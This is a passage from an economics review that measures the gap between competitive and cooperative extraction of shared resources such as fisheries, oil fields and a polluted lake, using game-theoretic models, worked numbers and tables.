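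These results depend on the study's pairing of growth laws with utility functions, which is needed for exact solutions. The ratio might be different for users with σ = 1 and logistic growth. The sites must also be well connected. With two users, each fished site must receive more than 15 percent of every other site's stock each year, or a user might not find enough fish at his own site to follow the equilibrium rule.

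### When separate decisions do no harm

The gap can vanish if catching fish is costly enough. Dasgupta and colleagues study a population of identical harvesters, each too small to affect the stock noticeably. A harvester's utility is u(c) minus a fixed cost per unit caught, so she stops when the marginal utility of the catch falls to that cost. Because she ignores her effect on the stock, she catches this amount as long as there are fish.

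Suppose each household wants to catch only 100 kilograms a year. The fishery has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes and logistic growth of up to 40 percent a year, so its maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year. With 750 households, the catch is 75 tonnes a year and the stock settles at 750 tonnes. An agreement could not improve on this, because every household can already catch as much as it wants forever. The benchmark is the sum of all payoffs, but any other weights would lead to the same plan.

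The limit is 1,000 households. With 1,250, the catch is 125 tonnes a year and the fish are gone after 22 years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a joint plan would gradually reduce the stock to 438 tonnes and the catch to 98 tonnes a year, or 79 kilograms per household. The households destroy the fishery by catching at most 27 percent more than they would under the plan. With 1,010 households, only 1 percent over the limit, the collapse takes about 147 years, so a fishery can look stable for generations before it fails.

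Better technology can push a community over the limit even if its population does not grow. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 0.5, halving the cost of fishing quadruples the amount each household wants to catch, and the limit falls from 1,000 households to 250. Impatience has no effect on the equilibrium. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that short-sightedness should not be used to explain such collapses, provided that a small stock grows faster than the discount rate.

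The harmless outcome also depends on where the stock starts. If a drought or disease reduced it below 250 tonnes, the 750 households would fish it to extinction, whereas a joint plan would let it recover. The model also assumes that fish do not become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer. In many fisheries they do, which would discourage fishing before the stock ran out, but each user would then raise the others' costs.

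Fast regrowth alone can also be enough to sustain a resource. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* analyzes a game in which, in equilibrium, users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it otherwise.

Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, ask whether one responsible population can sustain a resource that many others exploit. The responsible population rewards its members for consuming less when the resource is scarce, and their restraint helps it recover. Each of the M other populations has a leader who chooses an extraction rate to maximize that rate times the long-run resource level. For any given M, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the leaders choose the same rate and the resource survives, although its level may approach zero as M grows.

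The resource level depends on the reward for restraint when the resource is almost exhausted and nearly everyone else in the responsible population is also restrained. In Vahmian and Paarporn's numerical example, a reward of 0.8 keeps the resource at about 28 percent of its maximum, however many leaders there are. With a reward of 0.2, the level falls as the number of leaders grows, but never below about 9 percent. With a reward of −1, which means restraint is penalised even under those conditions, the level falls towards zero.

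Vahmian and Paarporn ask only whether the resource survives and use no cooperative benchmark. But the sum of the leaders' payoffs depends only on their total extraction, so leaders planning jointly would extract the same total as a single leader, which can serve as the benchmark. With a reward of 0.8, a single leader extracts as much as any number of competing leaders, so the gap is zero. In a special case where the resource level falls linearly as extraction rises, M competing leaders extract 2M/(M + 1) times as much as a single leader, as in the pasture model. This benchmark leaves out the responsible population, whose members would probably prefer less extraction.

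### When users leave too many fish

In one equilibrium of the Great Fish War, each country catches a fixed share of the stock, but the game has other equilibria. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) showed that players under-exploit the resource in some Markov-perfect equilibria of such games. According to Akao and Sorger (2012), Dutta and Sundaram's example uses Levhari and Mirman's model, and the stock converges to a higher level than under the plan that maximizes the countries' total payoff.

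A rule with a threshold shows how this can happen. Take α = 0.5 and β = 0.95 again, and suppose that both countries follow two instructions:

- If the stock is at least 0.60, share equally whatever catch will bring it to 0.60 next season. (Above about 0.97, each country prefers to leave slightly more fish, so they reach 0.60 after two seasons instead of one.)
- If the stock is below 0.60, catch 34 percent of it each, as in Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium.

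At a stock of 0.60, each country catches 0.12 a season. A country that cheated could catch 0.25 once, but the stock would then drop below the threshold and both countries would fish it down towards 0.31. Each would then catch only 0.11 a season, so the cheating country would end up worse off. A country also would not gain by rebuilding the stock once it is just below the threshold. The other country is then catching 0.21, so a country would have to cut its own catch to 0.03 to bring the stock back to 0.60 by itself. Following the rule is therefore each country's best reply at every stock level when the other country follows it too.

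The countries catch 40 percent of a stock of 0.60, whereas a joint plan would catch 53 percent and let the stock fall to 0.475. The extraction ratio is 0.76. Both countries would still gain from an agreement, by about 6 percent of their catch, because they are catching too little. Dutta and Sundaram proved more generally that Markov-perfect equilibria in these games may extract too much or too little, but their payoffs always fall short of the optimum.

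Countries under-extract only if a rival responds to the stock in an unusual way. A country that leaves one more fish benefits from its offspring next season, minus those its rival catches. If the rival's catch rises smoothly with the stock, each country saves less than a joint plan would, and the long-run stock is too low. The stock ends up too high only if the rival's catch falls as the stock rises, or drops suddenly at a threshold, as it does at 0.60.

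The threshold also has to be in the right place. With this kind of rule, it must lie between about 0.59 and 0.63. If it were lower, a country just below it would want to rebuild the stock, and if it were higher, cheating would pay. The countries also need to measure the stock accurately, and a single bad season could push it below the threshold for good. Under-extraction is therefore possible in theory but looks fragile as a prediction about real fisheries. (The rule uses only the current stock. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets countries respond to past catches as well, and gives conditions for a Pareto-optimal outcome.)

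Other games have many equilibria that all over-extract, but by very different amounts. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a standard model with a productive enough resource has infinitely many. Some keep the stock as close as we like to its efficient long-run level for as long as we like. Extracting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium if there are enough users.

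Sudden jumps in behaviour also appear in a recent numerical study of pollution. In *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026) developed a method for games too complicated to solve by hand. It starts with a guess at the users' strategy and its payoff, then updates each in turn until neither changes. They applied it to farmers whose phosphorus runs off into a shared lake. Each farmer benefits from releasing phosphorus but is harmed by the phosphorus in the water, and beyond a certain point the lake can tip from clear to murky. The cooperative benchmark maximizes the total payoff of identical farmers.

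With two users and a low, fixed amount of phosphorus in the mud, the lake settles at a phosphorus level of 0.88 in the Markov-perfect equilibrium and 0.85 under cooperation. With three users, the equilibrium level is 0.92. When the amount in the mud can also change, the levels for two users are 0.81 in equilibrium and 0.78 under cooperation. Payoffs at these long-run levels are almost the same with and without cooperation. Cai and colleagues suggest that users who follow Markov-perfect strategies could come close to the cooperative outcome without regulation.

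The gap is larger if the lake starts out badly polluted. When the mud holds little phosphorus, each of two users starting from the worst point gets a payoff of −71 in equilibrium and −67 under cooperation. With three users, the payoffs are −86 and −77. At the discount rate implied by the study's figures, about 4 percent, the loss from not cooperating is equivalent to cutting each user's phosphorus releases at every date, by roughly 15 percent with two users and 30 percent with three, without making the lake any cleaner.

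In the equilibrium that Cai and colleagues found, releases jump near the long-run phosphorus level, much as catches jump at the threshold in the fish war. The jump may help explain why the users come so close to cooperation. Each user also suffers directly from a dirty lake, whereas in the Great Fish War users value the fish left in the sea only as future catch. Cai and colleagues point out that the lake game may have other equilibria that their method did not find, and the gap may be larger in those.

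## How does the gap depend on what users can observe and commit to?

Two oil firms share a field, have logarithmic utility and both discount at 5 percent. If each keeps adjusting its output to the remaining stock, they deplete the field twice as fast as they would under a joint plan. If each instead commits at the start to its output for all future dates, they do not over-extract at all. The gap therefore depends on which Nash equilibrium is used, just as it depends on which Pareto-optimal plan is used.

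### Committing to a whole path

In an open-loop equilibrium, each user chooses a complete extraction path at the start, and each path is the best reply to the others. If the second firm commits to a path that uses 50 of the field's 100 million barrels, the other 50 million are available to the first firm whenever it wants them, because the second firm will not take more even if the first leaves oil in the ground. The first firm therefore plans like the sole owner of 50 million barrels, starting at 2.5 million a year and reducing its output by 5 percent a year. The second firm reasons the same way, so together they initially extract 5 million barrels a year, the same as under a joint plan, and the extraction ratio is 1.

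An equal split is not the only possibility. If the second firm commits to using 70 million barrels, the first firm's best reply is to spread out the other 30 million, and the second firm then has no reason to change its own path. In general, user i can have any share sᵢ of the initial stock x₀, and his equilibrium path is

cᵢ(t) = rᵢ · sᵢ · x₀ · e^(−rᵢt)

This is also what he would extract under the Pareto-optimal plan that gives him that share. With logarithmic utility, every Pareto optimum in which each user gets some oil is therefore an open-loop equilibrium, and every open-loop equilibrium with finite payoffs is Pareto optimal. But the theory doesn't determine how the users split the oil. For firms that discount at 2 and 10 percent, the depletion rate could be anywhere between those two rates.

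With logarithmic utility, no user would let the field run dry, because zero consumption is infinitely bad. When σ is below 1, a user may gain by emptying the reserve early and taking the oil that his rivals had scheduled for later. If he does this when the fraction z of the oil would otherwise have been left, his payoff is proportional to

[s + (1 − s)z]^(1−σ) · (1 − z)^σ

where s is his planned share. Waiting (z = 0) is best only if s is at least 1 − σ. At σ = 0.75, two users can therefore split the oil in any way that gives each at least a quarter. N users can all have large enough shares only if σ is at least (N − 1)/N, which is also the threshold below which the proportional Markov equilibrium disappears. Other economists have questioned whether equilibria exist in games of this kind. *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* (1986) derives a condition that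 every equilibrium of a simple model must meet, with severe consequences for existence claims in three earlier papers.

### Clemhout and Wan's objection

Clemhout and Wan argued against using open-loop strategies for shared resources, partly because the equilibria are not subgame-perfect, meaning the strategies are not best replies in every situation that could arise. Each open-loop equilibrium fits only one initial stock.

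Suppose two firms have each committed to a schedule for extracting half of the field, and 10 million barrels leak away in year ten. If they keep to their schedules, the field runs dry in year 46. If they instead discover an extra 10 million barrels, their schedules leave that oil in the ground. In both cases the firms would want new schedules. Cai and colleagues call open-loop equilibria weakly time-consistent, because the firms have no reason to change their plans as long as everything goes as expected. They call Markov-perfect equilibria strongly time-consistent, because the strategies remain best replies after a surprise.

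Their second reason, which concerns policy, is that a model of a shared resource should help identify why users waste it. In the open-loop version of the oil game, users waste nothing, because each user's rivals follow a fixed extraction path and do not respond when that user saves a barrel.

These are good reasons to reject open-loop strategies for firms that can change their output freely, but they are weaker for firms bound by enforced long-term contracts. According to Long, early work on exhaustible resources often used open-loop equilibria, and the emphasis later shifted to Markov-perfect ones. The date of a study can therefore affect how large a gap it finds.

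### Three ways to play the Great Fish War

*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2006) compares three kinds of strategy in Levhari and Mirman's Great Fish War. Countries can follow a fixed schedule, respond to the current stock, or respond to the full history, including past catches.

Under fixed schedules, a country that leaves a fish in the sea keeps all of the extra stock this produces next season. Under Markov strategies, its rival catches part of that extra stock, 34 percent when α = 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. The conditions for a best reply in the two cases differ only in this way, and this difference accounts for the whole gap. The table uses the same numbers and assumes that the countries catch equal amounts.

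| Strategies | Total catch (% of stock) | Extraction ratio | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedules | 53 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Response to the current stock (Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium) | 69 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Response to past catches | 37 to 69 | 0.71 to 1.31 | 0.63 to 0.31 |

Amir and Nannerup describe efficiency as U-shaped in the amount of information countries use. It is highest when countries follow fixed schedules, lowest when they respond only to the stock, and may reach its maximum again when they can respond to past catches. They place the long-run stock in this last case between those in the other two. But the condition they use, from Cave, also allows agreements under which countries catch too little, so the range in the table extends below a ratio of 1.

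Fixed schedules are efficient in this game because neither country's later catches respond to what the other leaves behind. Calling this a matter of information is perhaps misleading, because nothing in the game is random and a country on a fixed schedule can calculate the stock at every date without observing it.

The difference between fixed schedules and Markov strategies can determine whether a resource survives. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage each season. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a growth rate of 8 percent, the stock, net of harvests, expands by 2.6 percent a season under fixed schedules and shrinks by 2.3 percent under Markov strategies.

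Amir and Nannerup, disagreeing with Clemhout and Wan, call the open-loop equilibrium of the Great Fish War subgame-perfect because it coincides with the joint plan, which is optimal from every stock level. That holds for a planner who recalculates the catch when the stock changes, but not for two countries on fixed schedules. At the long-run stock of 0.475, the countries together catch 0.25 a season. If a disease cut the stock to 0.30, the same catch would leave 0.05 to breed, and the next season's stock of 0.23 would be smaller than the scheduled catch. The countries could instead each agree to catch 26 percent of whatever stock they find, but that would not be an equilibrium, because a country whose rival does this would prefer to catch 39 percent.

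Amir and Nannerup propose that a regulator ask each user for a complete extraction plan and penalize later departures from it. Users would submit their plans without negotiating. If everybody else keeps to a fixed plan, no user gains by departing from his own, so the regulator would only have to watch for several users departing together. Amir and Nannerup contrast this with quotas, which European Union members have repeatedly exceeded. In their model, however, a fixed schedule of quotas for the same amounts would be just as safe from cheating, so their scheme has an advantage only over quotas that are revised when the stock changes. The scheme also requires that users affect one another only through the stock and that the stock's growth is not random.

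### Agreements backed by threats

Countries that can observe each other's catches can cooperate without a binding contract. In Cave's version of the Great Fish War, they use a trigger strategy: both follow an agreed path until either breaches it, then both return to Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because each country's behaviour after the breach is a best reply to the other's.

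A country that cheats on the equal-shares joint plan catches 39 percent of the stock for one season instead of 26 percent, and loses the benefits of cooperation from then on. It has no reason to cheat if

β[ln(2 − αβ) − (1 − αβ) ln 2] ≥ (1 − β)[ln(1 + αβ) − αβ ln 2]

The left-hand side is proportional to the discounted loss from the breakdown and the right-hand side to the gain in the season of the breach. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the loss is about 19 times the gain.

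For α = 0.5, the joint plan holds if β is at least 0.55. The threshold is 0.50 for a resource that does not regrow and approaches 0.61 for one that regrows very fast. With one fishing season a year, a country would fall below the threshold only if it discounted the future at more than 60 percent a year, whatever the value of α. By this condition, almost any two countries could fish efficiently without a contract.

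Many countries do not, so the condition must leave out something important. It may leave out the difficulty of detecting breaches, since the countries in Cave's model see every catch immediately. It may also leave out renegotiation. After a breach, both countries would gain by forgiving it and starting again, but if they expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters them. Cave therefore also looked for agreements that would hold even if the countries could renegotiate. Cave concluded that threats can make both countries better off but that repeated or severe breaches limit how far they can cooperate.

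### Commitments that expire

Real commitments usually last for some years, between the extremes of an instant and forever. Reinganum and Stokey (1981), in *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource*, published in a journal in 1985, made the length of this period central to the analysis. They showed that users extract efficiently if they can commit to paths over the entire planning horizon. (Theirs is one of the three papers whose existence claims the 1986 article put in doubt.)

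The two oil firms show what happens in between. Suppose they fix their output for L years at a time, then look at the remaining stock and commit again. Let x_L be the stock at the end of the first period. With logarithmic utility, a firm's best path satisfies

e^(−rt)/c(t) = e^(−rL)/(r · x_L)

so that a barrel is worth as much at each date within the period as it is when left for the next round. Each firm then extracts (e^(rL) − 1) · x_L barrels over the period. Solving for x_L gives the extraction ratio at the initial stock for N users:

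N / [N − (N − 1)e^(−rL)]

With no commitment, L is zero and the ratio is N. As L grows, the ratio approaches 1.

| Length of commitment | Extraction ratio at the start | Average depletion rate over the period (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| 1 year | 1.91 | 9.8 |
| 5 years | 1.64 | 9.0 |
| 10 years | 1.44 | 8.3 |
| 20 years | 1.23 | 7.4 |
| 50 years | 1.04 | 6.3 |
| Forever | 1 | 5 |

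Short commitments help very little, and the ratio at the start overstates the benefit of longer ones. With ten-year commitments, the firms begin by extracting 7.2 percent of the stock a year, but by the end of the decade they extract 10 percent a year, as they would without any commitment. They speed up because each firm knows that any oil left at that point goes back into the common pool.

### Many Markov equilibria

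When users can respond only to the current stock and cannot commit, a model may still have more than one equilibrium. Clemhout and Wan showed, with two-user examples, that one model can have a continuum of Markov equilibria, each producing a different extraction path.

For identical oil firms with logarithmic utility, we can find the symmetric equilibria directly. Let each firm extract φ(x) when the stock is x, where φ is a smooth function. The condition for a best reply is 1/φ = V′, as before, and putting this into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for two firms gives

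rV = ln φ − 2

Differentiating both sides gives φ′ = r. Each firm's extraction must therefore rise by r for every extra barrel in the ground, and

φ(x) = r(x − x̄)

for some constant x̄. The usual equilibrium has x̄ = 0. If x̄ is positive, the firms slow down as the stock approaches x̄ and never extract the rest. They would normally want to, so this can be an equilibrium only if going below x̄ would set off a race that empties the field. With logarithmic utility an empty field is infinitely bad, and once one firm is racing, the other cannot prevent it. Racing is then as good a reply as any other.

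If x̄ is 50 million barrels, each firm starts by extracting 2.5 million barrels a year, as under the joint plan. The extraction ratio is therefore 1, even though half the oil is never extracted. The resource equivalent falls from 0.74 to 0.37. These equilibria satisfy the formal definition, but they are hard to believe because they rely on a threat of mutual ruin. The usual equilibrium is the best of them for both firms.

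Games with resources that regrow can have less artificial alternative equilibria. Dockner and Sorger found a continuum of equilibria in a renewable resource game for one value of σ, and *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* extends the result to other utility functions with σ no higher than (N − 1)/N. In these equilibria, users harvest at full capacity while the stock is above its efficient long-run level. Once it falls to that level, they cut back abruptly, and the stock then declines gradually.

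In one example, two users with σ = 0.4 and a discount rate of 5 percent share a fishery with logistic growth of up to 40 percent a year. Each can catch up to half of the carrying capacity in a year. The efficient long-run stock is 44 percent of capacity. In some equilibria the stock stays near that level for a long time, but even then it eventually settles below 37.5 percent. In the most destructive equilibrium, both users fish at the maximum rate until no fish are left, which takes about 13 months from a full stock. Starting from a full stock, the users fish equally fast at first in both kinds of equilibrium, so the extraction ratio at the initial stock is the same whether or not they go on to wipe out the fishery.

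### Is the usual equilibrium the worst one?

Most economists have worked with linear or at least continuous strategies because they are easier to solve for. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, studied identical countries that benefit from their own emissions and suffer from the total stock of pollution. They proved that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium with continuous strategies. Every symmetric equilibrium in which emissions jump at certain pollution levels, but payoffs don't, is at least as good for all countries as the continuous one, from every starting point.

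Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) measure the difference in a simple climate model with five major powers and a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Compared with a baseline in which countries ignore the damage from pollution, the linear equilibrium achieves a little over half of the possible gain from cooperation. The best equilibrium for each starting point achieves 80 to 100 percent of it.

In one of the better equilibria, countries emit heavily until the carbon stock reaches 0.6 trillion tonnes, then cut emissions sharply to hold it there. If the stock rises further, every country lets its emissions grow and the stock drifts towards 3.7 trillion tonnes, so each country has a reason to keep its emissions down. In the linear equilibrium, each country has a reason to emit more, because it expects the others to emit less when the stock is higher and so offset part of the increase.

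If payoffs as well as emissions can jump, some equilibria are worse than the linear one when the stock is already high. In these equilibria, all countries pollute heavily because none could bring the stock down alone. No single equilibrium is best from every stock level, so countries that start with the best one may later want to switch to another. Jaakkola and Wagener suspect that their equilibria would survive small random shocks but have not proved it.

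They expect similar results for renewable resources. But in the oil game, where the resource does not regrow, the linear equilibrium was the best of the smooth symmetric ones, so economists cannot assume in general that the linear equilibrium overstates the gap.

### What a reported gap has to specify

The measured gap depends on the choice of equilibrium and Pareto benchmark. The table varies both for the oil firms that discount at 2 and 10 percent. Its last three columns give the extraction ratio against three of the earlier benchmarks.

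| Equilibrium | Initial depletion rate (% a year) | Equal weights | Equal split | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Markov equilibrium | 12 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.26 |
| Ten-year commitments | 10.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| Permanent commitment, half the oil each | 6 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.63 |

The bottom row has ratios both above and below 1, even though the firms waste nothing in that equilibrium. The other two benchmarks divide the oil differently, so their ratios measure redistribution.

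Production data alone cannot show which equilibrium the users are playing. Clemhout and Wan showed that a continuum of models can produce the same observed path. Suppose that two identical firms deplete a field by 10 percent a year. They may discount at 5 percent and adjust their extraction to the remaining stock, which gives an extraction ratio of 2, or they may discount at 10 percent and have committed to fixed paths, which gives a ratio of 1. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs separate evidence about the firms' discount rate or about how one firm reacts when the other changes its output.

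Proportional strategies are still a reasonable default for users who cannot commit, because they are simple and do not depend on a precise threshold. Levhari and Mirman also gave a deeper reason in the Great Fish War. They solved the game for a fixed number of seasons, working backwards from the last one, and then let the number of seasons grow. Their equilibrium is the limit of these solutions. Threats cannot support cooperation when the last season is known, because nobody has a reason to hold back in that season, and therefore none in the season before it.

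The case for predicting the linear equilibrium is weaker when users can talk to each other. Jaakkola and Wagener argue that we should not expect players who understand the game and can communicate to choose an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* gives some evidence that play can vary, since pairs of laboratory subjects settled at several different stock levels. An analyst should therefore report the best equilibrium alongside the linear one when the users are a few governments that meet every year. The proportional equilibrium is the more plausible prediction for many farmers who pump from the same aquifer and rarely meet.

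## What changes when the resource is sold on a market?

In most of the games so far, users consumed what they extracted, so they affected one another only through the stock. Firms that sell oil in the same market also affect one another through the price. A firm that pumps more today lowers the price of every barrel sold today, including its own, so it has a reason to pump less. Harstad and Liski (2012), in *Games and Resources*, conclude that users extract too much too early from a common pool, whereas private owners with market power extract too little too late.

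Firms that share a stock and a market have both incentives. How fast they extract also affects consumers, so an economist must decide whether the Pareto benchmark should include consumers.

### Two firms and their customers

Suppose two firms share one unit of oil, which costs nothing to extract, and sell it over two periods. If they together sell Q in a period, the price is 1 − Q. Money in the second period is worth half as much as money in the first. The firms split the remaining oil equally in the second period.

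If they sell Q in the first period, they sell 1 − Q in the second, at a price of Q. A firm that sells q in the first period therefore earns

q(1 − Q) + ¼Q(1 − Q)

in present value. Each firm chooses q to maximize this, given the other's choice. When both do so, Q is 0.625.

If the benchmark counts only the firms, the Pareto-optimal plan is the one a cartel would choose. The firms' joint profit is 1.5Q(1 − Q), which is highest when Q is 0.5. They may disagree over how to divide the profit, but not over the timing.

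Buyers also gain from the oil. Their consumer surplus, the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, is Q²/2 in the first period. The sum of profits and consumer surplus is highest when Q is 2/3, which makes the price in the first period equal to the discounted price in the second.

| Path | Sales in the first period | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
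| Nash equilibrium | 0.625 | 0.352 | 0.230 | 0.582 |
| Highest total surplus | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.583 |

The firms' extraction ratio is 1.25 (too fast) when the benchmark is the cartel, but 0.94 (too slow) when it is the plan with the highest total surplus.

Maximizing total surplus also uses equal weights and relies on side payments. The firms earn less under that plan than in equilibrium, so they would accept it only if consumers compensated them. If money changes hands only through the market price, selling more in the first period helps consumers and hurts the firms whenever first-period sales, Q, are above 0.5. Every path with Q between 0.5 and 1 is then Pareto optimal, including the Nash path, so the ratio could be anything from 0.63 to 1.25, depending on which one is the benchmark.

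Splitting the oil into two private halves would remove the common-pool problem but leave consumers worse off here. The firms would sell 0.556 in the first period, and total surplus would fall from 0.582 to 0.574, because sharing the stock had offset most of the effect of market power.

### Whose payoffs belong in the comparison?

A benchmark that counts only the firms' profits measures what an agreement would be worth to them. It may suit a government whose fishing fleet sells its whole catch abroad, but it is hard to defend for a regulator whose own consumers buy the fish. In the example, moving from the equilibrium to the cartel would raise profits by 0.023 but cost consumers 0.043, so part of the apparent gain from cooperation is a transfer from buyers.

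Burning oil can also harm people other than the firms and consumers. If each unit burned did 0.125 of damage to them, the plan that counted everyone's interests would sell 0.625 in the first period, the same amount as the competing firms sell.

Counting consumers' welfare can favour slower extraction. In *Consumer surplus-enhancing cooperation in a natural resource oligopoly*, Colombo and Labrecciosa find that when sellers of a shared renewable resource cooperate more, output falls at first but later rises above its old level because the stock has recovered. Consumers can gain overall, even after discounting. Benchekroun, Ray Chaudhuri and Tasneem (2019), in *On the Impact of Trade in a Common Property Renewable Resource Oligopoly*, similarly find that free trade can lower the discounted sum of consumer surplus.

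A cartel follows the efficient extraction path if its firms are together too small to move the price, as when two companies share one modest field and sell on the world market. Harstad and Liski find that it also does so if demand has a constant price elasticity and extraction costs nothing, because the cartel's revenue from an extra barrel is then a fixed fraction of the price. With a straight-line demand curve, buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises, so the cartel sells too little early on.

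### Large and small stocks

With a straight-line demand curve, the same two firms may extract too slowly when oil is plentiful and too fast when it is scarce. In *Social Welfare in a Common Property Oligopoly*, Karp (1992) showed that the total output of m firms sharing a nonrenewable stock lies between the total outputs of m − 1 and m firms selling an ordinary product. If the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and production is free, m firms selling an ordinary product sell m/(m + 1) in total. Two firms sharing an oil field therefore always sell between 0.5 and 0.67 a year until the field is empty. Under an efficient plan, they would sell more than that from a large field and gradually reduce sales to zero as it emptied.

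The table shows the extraction ratio for two such firms when they continuously adjust output to the stock and discount at 5 percent a year. A stock of 1 is the amount buyers would use in a year if oil were free.

| Remaining stock | Sales per year in equilibrium | Ratio to the cartel | Ratio to the plan with the highest total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
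| 2 | 0.54 | 2.13 | 1.41 |

A regulator could try to balance the two problems by controlling the number of firms. In the two-period example, N firms together sell (N + 0.5)/(N + 2) in the first period. Two firms sell slightly less than under the plan that maximizes total surplus, and three sell slightly more, at 0.7. But the best number of firms usually changes with the stock. Mason and Polasky (1997), in *The Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons*, found this for a resource that becomes more expensive to harvest as it gets scarcer. They also found that a single firm is best only in special circumstances.

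*Too many or too few?* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Simon, 2023) derives the exact condition for one number of firms to remain best throughout. The gap between price and cost, which reflects market power, must respond to the stock in the same proportion as the gap between the social and private values of oil left in the ground. The regulator can then charge a licence fee that attracts the right number of firms. The paper explains that this is possible only if extraction costs depend on the stock. The condition is demanding, and the right fee depends on values that a regulator cannot observe directly.

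### Sinn's oil market

Sinn (1984), in *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures*, assumed constant-elasticity demand and costless extraction, so the cartel's plan is also the efficient one and there is only one benchmark. In the model, n identical firms have separate holdings, but oil seeps between them. If a firm leaves an extra barrel underground, a fraction α of it seeps to its neighbours each year. Firms can also store oil in leakproof tanks, at a cost that rises with the amount stored.

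On the efficient path, the price rises at the interest rate, r. Economists call this the Hotelling rule. If the price rose faster, a barrel would be worth more to later buyers than to today's, even after discounting, so moving sales to later dates would raise total surplus. In Sinn's equilibrium, the price must also compensate firms for seepage. While oil remains underground, it rises at the rate

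r + α · nη/(nη − 1)

where η is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The factor after α is greater than 1 because seepage hurts a firm twice. The firm loses the oil, and its neighbours then sell that oil and lower the price of everything the firm itself sells.

The second loss depends on what the firm expects its neighbours to do. Kemp and Long assumed in 1980 that a firm expects its neighbours to leave the extra oil underground, where the firm can recover it later. Firms then do not over-extract, just as they did not when they committed to fixed schedules. In a 1977 model by Khalatbari, the firm expects to lose the oil but does not expect anyone to sell it. With an interest rate of 5 percent, 12 firms, an elasticity of 0.5 and seepage of 7.5 percent a year, the price would rise by 5 percent a year under Kemp and Long's assumption,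 12.5 percent under Khalatbari's and 14 percent under Sinn's.

Sinn admits that his assumption is not fully rational either. For firms that correctly foresee their rivals' reactions and can each reach the whole stock at once, he refers readers to McMillan and Sinn's *Oligopolistic Extraction of a Common Property Resource* (1984). *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* also casts doubt on the claims in that paper and in Kemp and Long's work that an equilibrium exists. As in the cake-eating game with a low σ, there may be no equilibrium in which each firm extracts a fixed fraction of the stock. If the elasticity is constant and above 1, every firm would want to pump more than all its rivals combined.

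Storage reduces the waste in Sinn's model but does not remove it. Because the price rises faster than the interest rate, firms can profit by pumping oil early and selling it later. If tanks were free, this would restore the efficient path. With costly tanks and a large enough initial stock, firms first pump more than they sell and store the rest, until no oil is left underground. They then sell from the tanks, and the growth rate of the price falls gradually towards the interest rate. At every level of the total remaining stock, they still sell more than is efficient. The spending on tanks is also wasteful, because oil can be stored in the ground for free.

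### Who owns which wells

Sinn used the model to compare different kinds of merger. Suppose 12 firms work six oil fields, in three groups of four that each share two fields. A firm loses less oil to seepage when fewer firms share its fields, because it owns more of the wells and so recovers more of the oil that leaves any one of them. If m firms share each field, let α be 10 percent times (1 − 1/m). The table again uses an interest rate of 5 percent and an elasticity of 0.5. Its last column assumes that firms cannot store oil, so the extraction ratio is the rate of price increase divided by the interest rate.

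| Ownership | Firms in the market | Firms sharing each field | Price increase while oil is underground (% a year) | Extraction ratio without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Firms from different groups merge | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Firms swap holdings so that fewer share each field | 12 | 2 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Firms within each group merge in pairs | 6 | 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
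| One owner per field | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Mergers between firms from different groups speed up extraction, although economists usually expect market power to slow it down. A larger firm sells more oil, so it loses more when neighbours lower the price by selling oil that seeped away from it. This gives it more reason to extract quickly. With a linear demand curve, the usual incentive to hold back would work against this effect.

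Mergers within a group reduce seepage losses but also create larger firms, so they can help or hurt. At an elasticity of 0.25, merging firms in pairs would raise the rate of price increase from 16 to 20 percent. Sinn therefore recommends more competition in the market and less within each field. Market competition alone cannot solve the problem, because even with countless firms, the price would rise by 12.5 percent a year if four of them shared each field.

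### A small difference in costs

Sinn assumed that all firms are identical. In *Some Effects of Asymmetries in a Common Pool Natural Resource Oligopoly*, Benchekroun, Gaudet and Lohoues (2012) modelled firms that sell fish from a shared stock and face linear demand. They showed that the slightest difference in costs between firms can eliminate an equilibrium that exists when all firms have the same costs.

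Suppose two firms can fish at no cost, the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the total amount they sell per year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The stock grows by 20 percent a year up to half its capacity of 12, and growth then declines steadily to zero at full capacity. In one Markov-perfect equilibrium, when fish are plentiful, each firm sells a third of a unit a year, as it would if the supply were unlimited. If the stock starts out unfished, it settles at 8.7. That is less than the 9.5 a cartel would keep to maximize the firms' joint profit, but more than the 7 that would maximize total surplus, which also counts consumers' gains.

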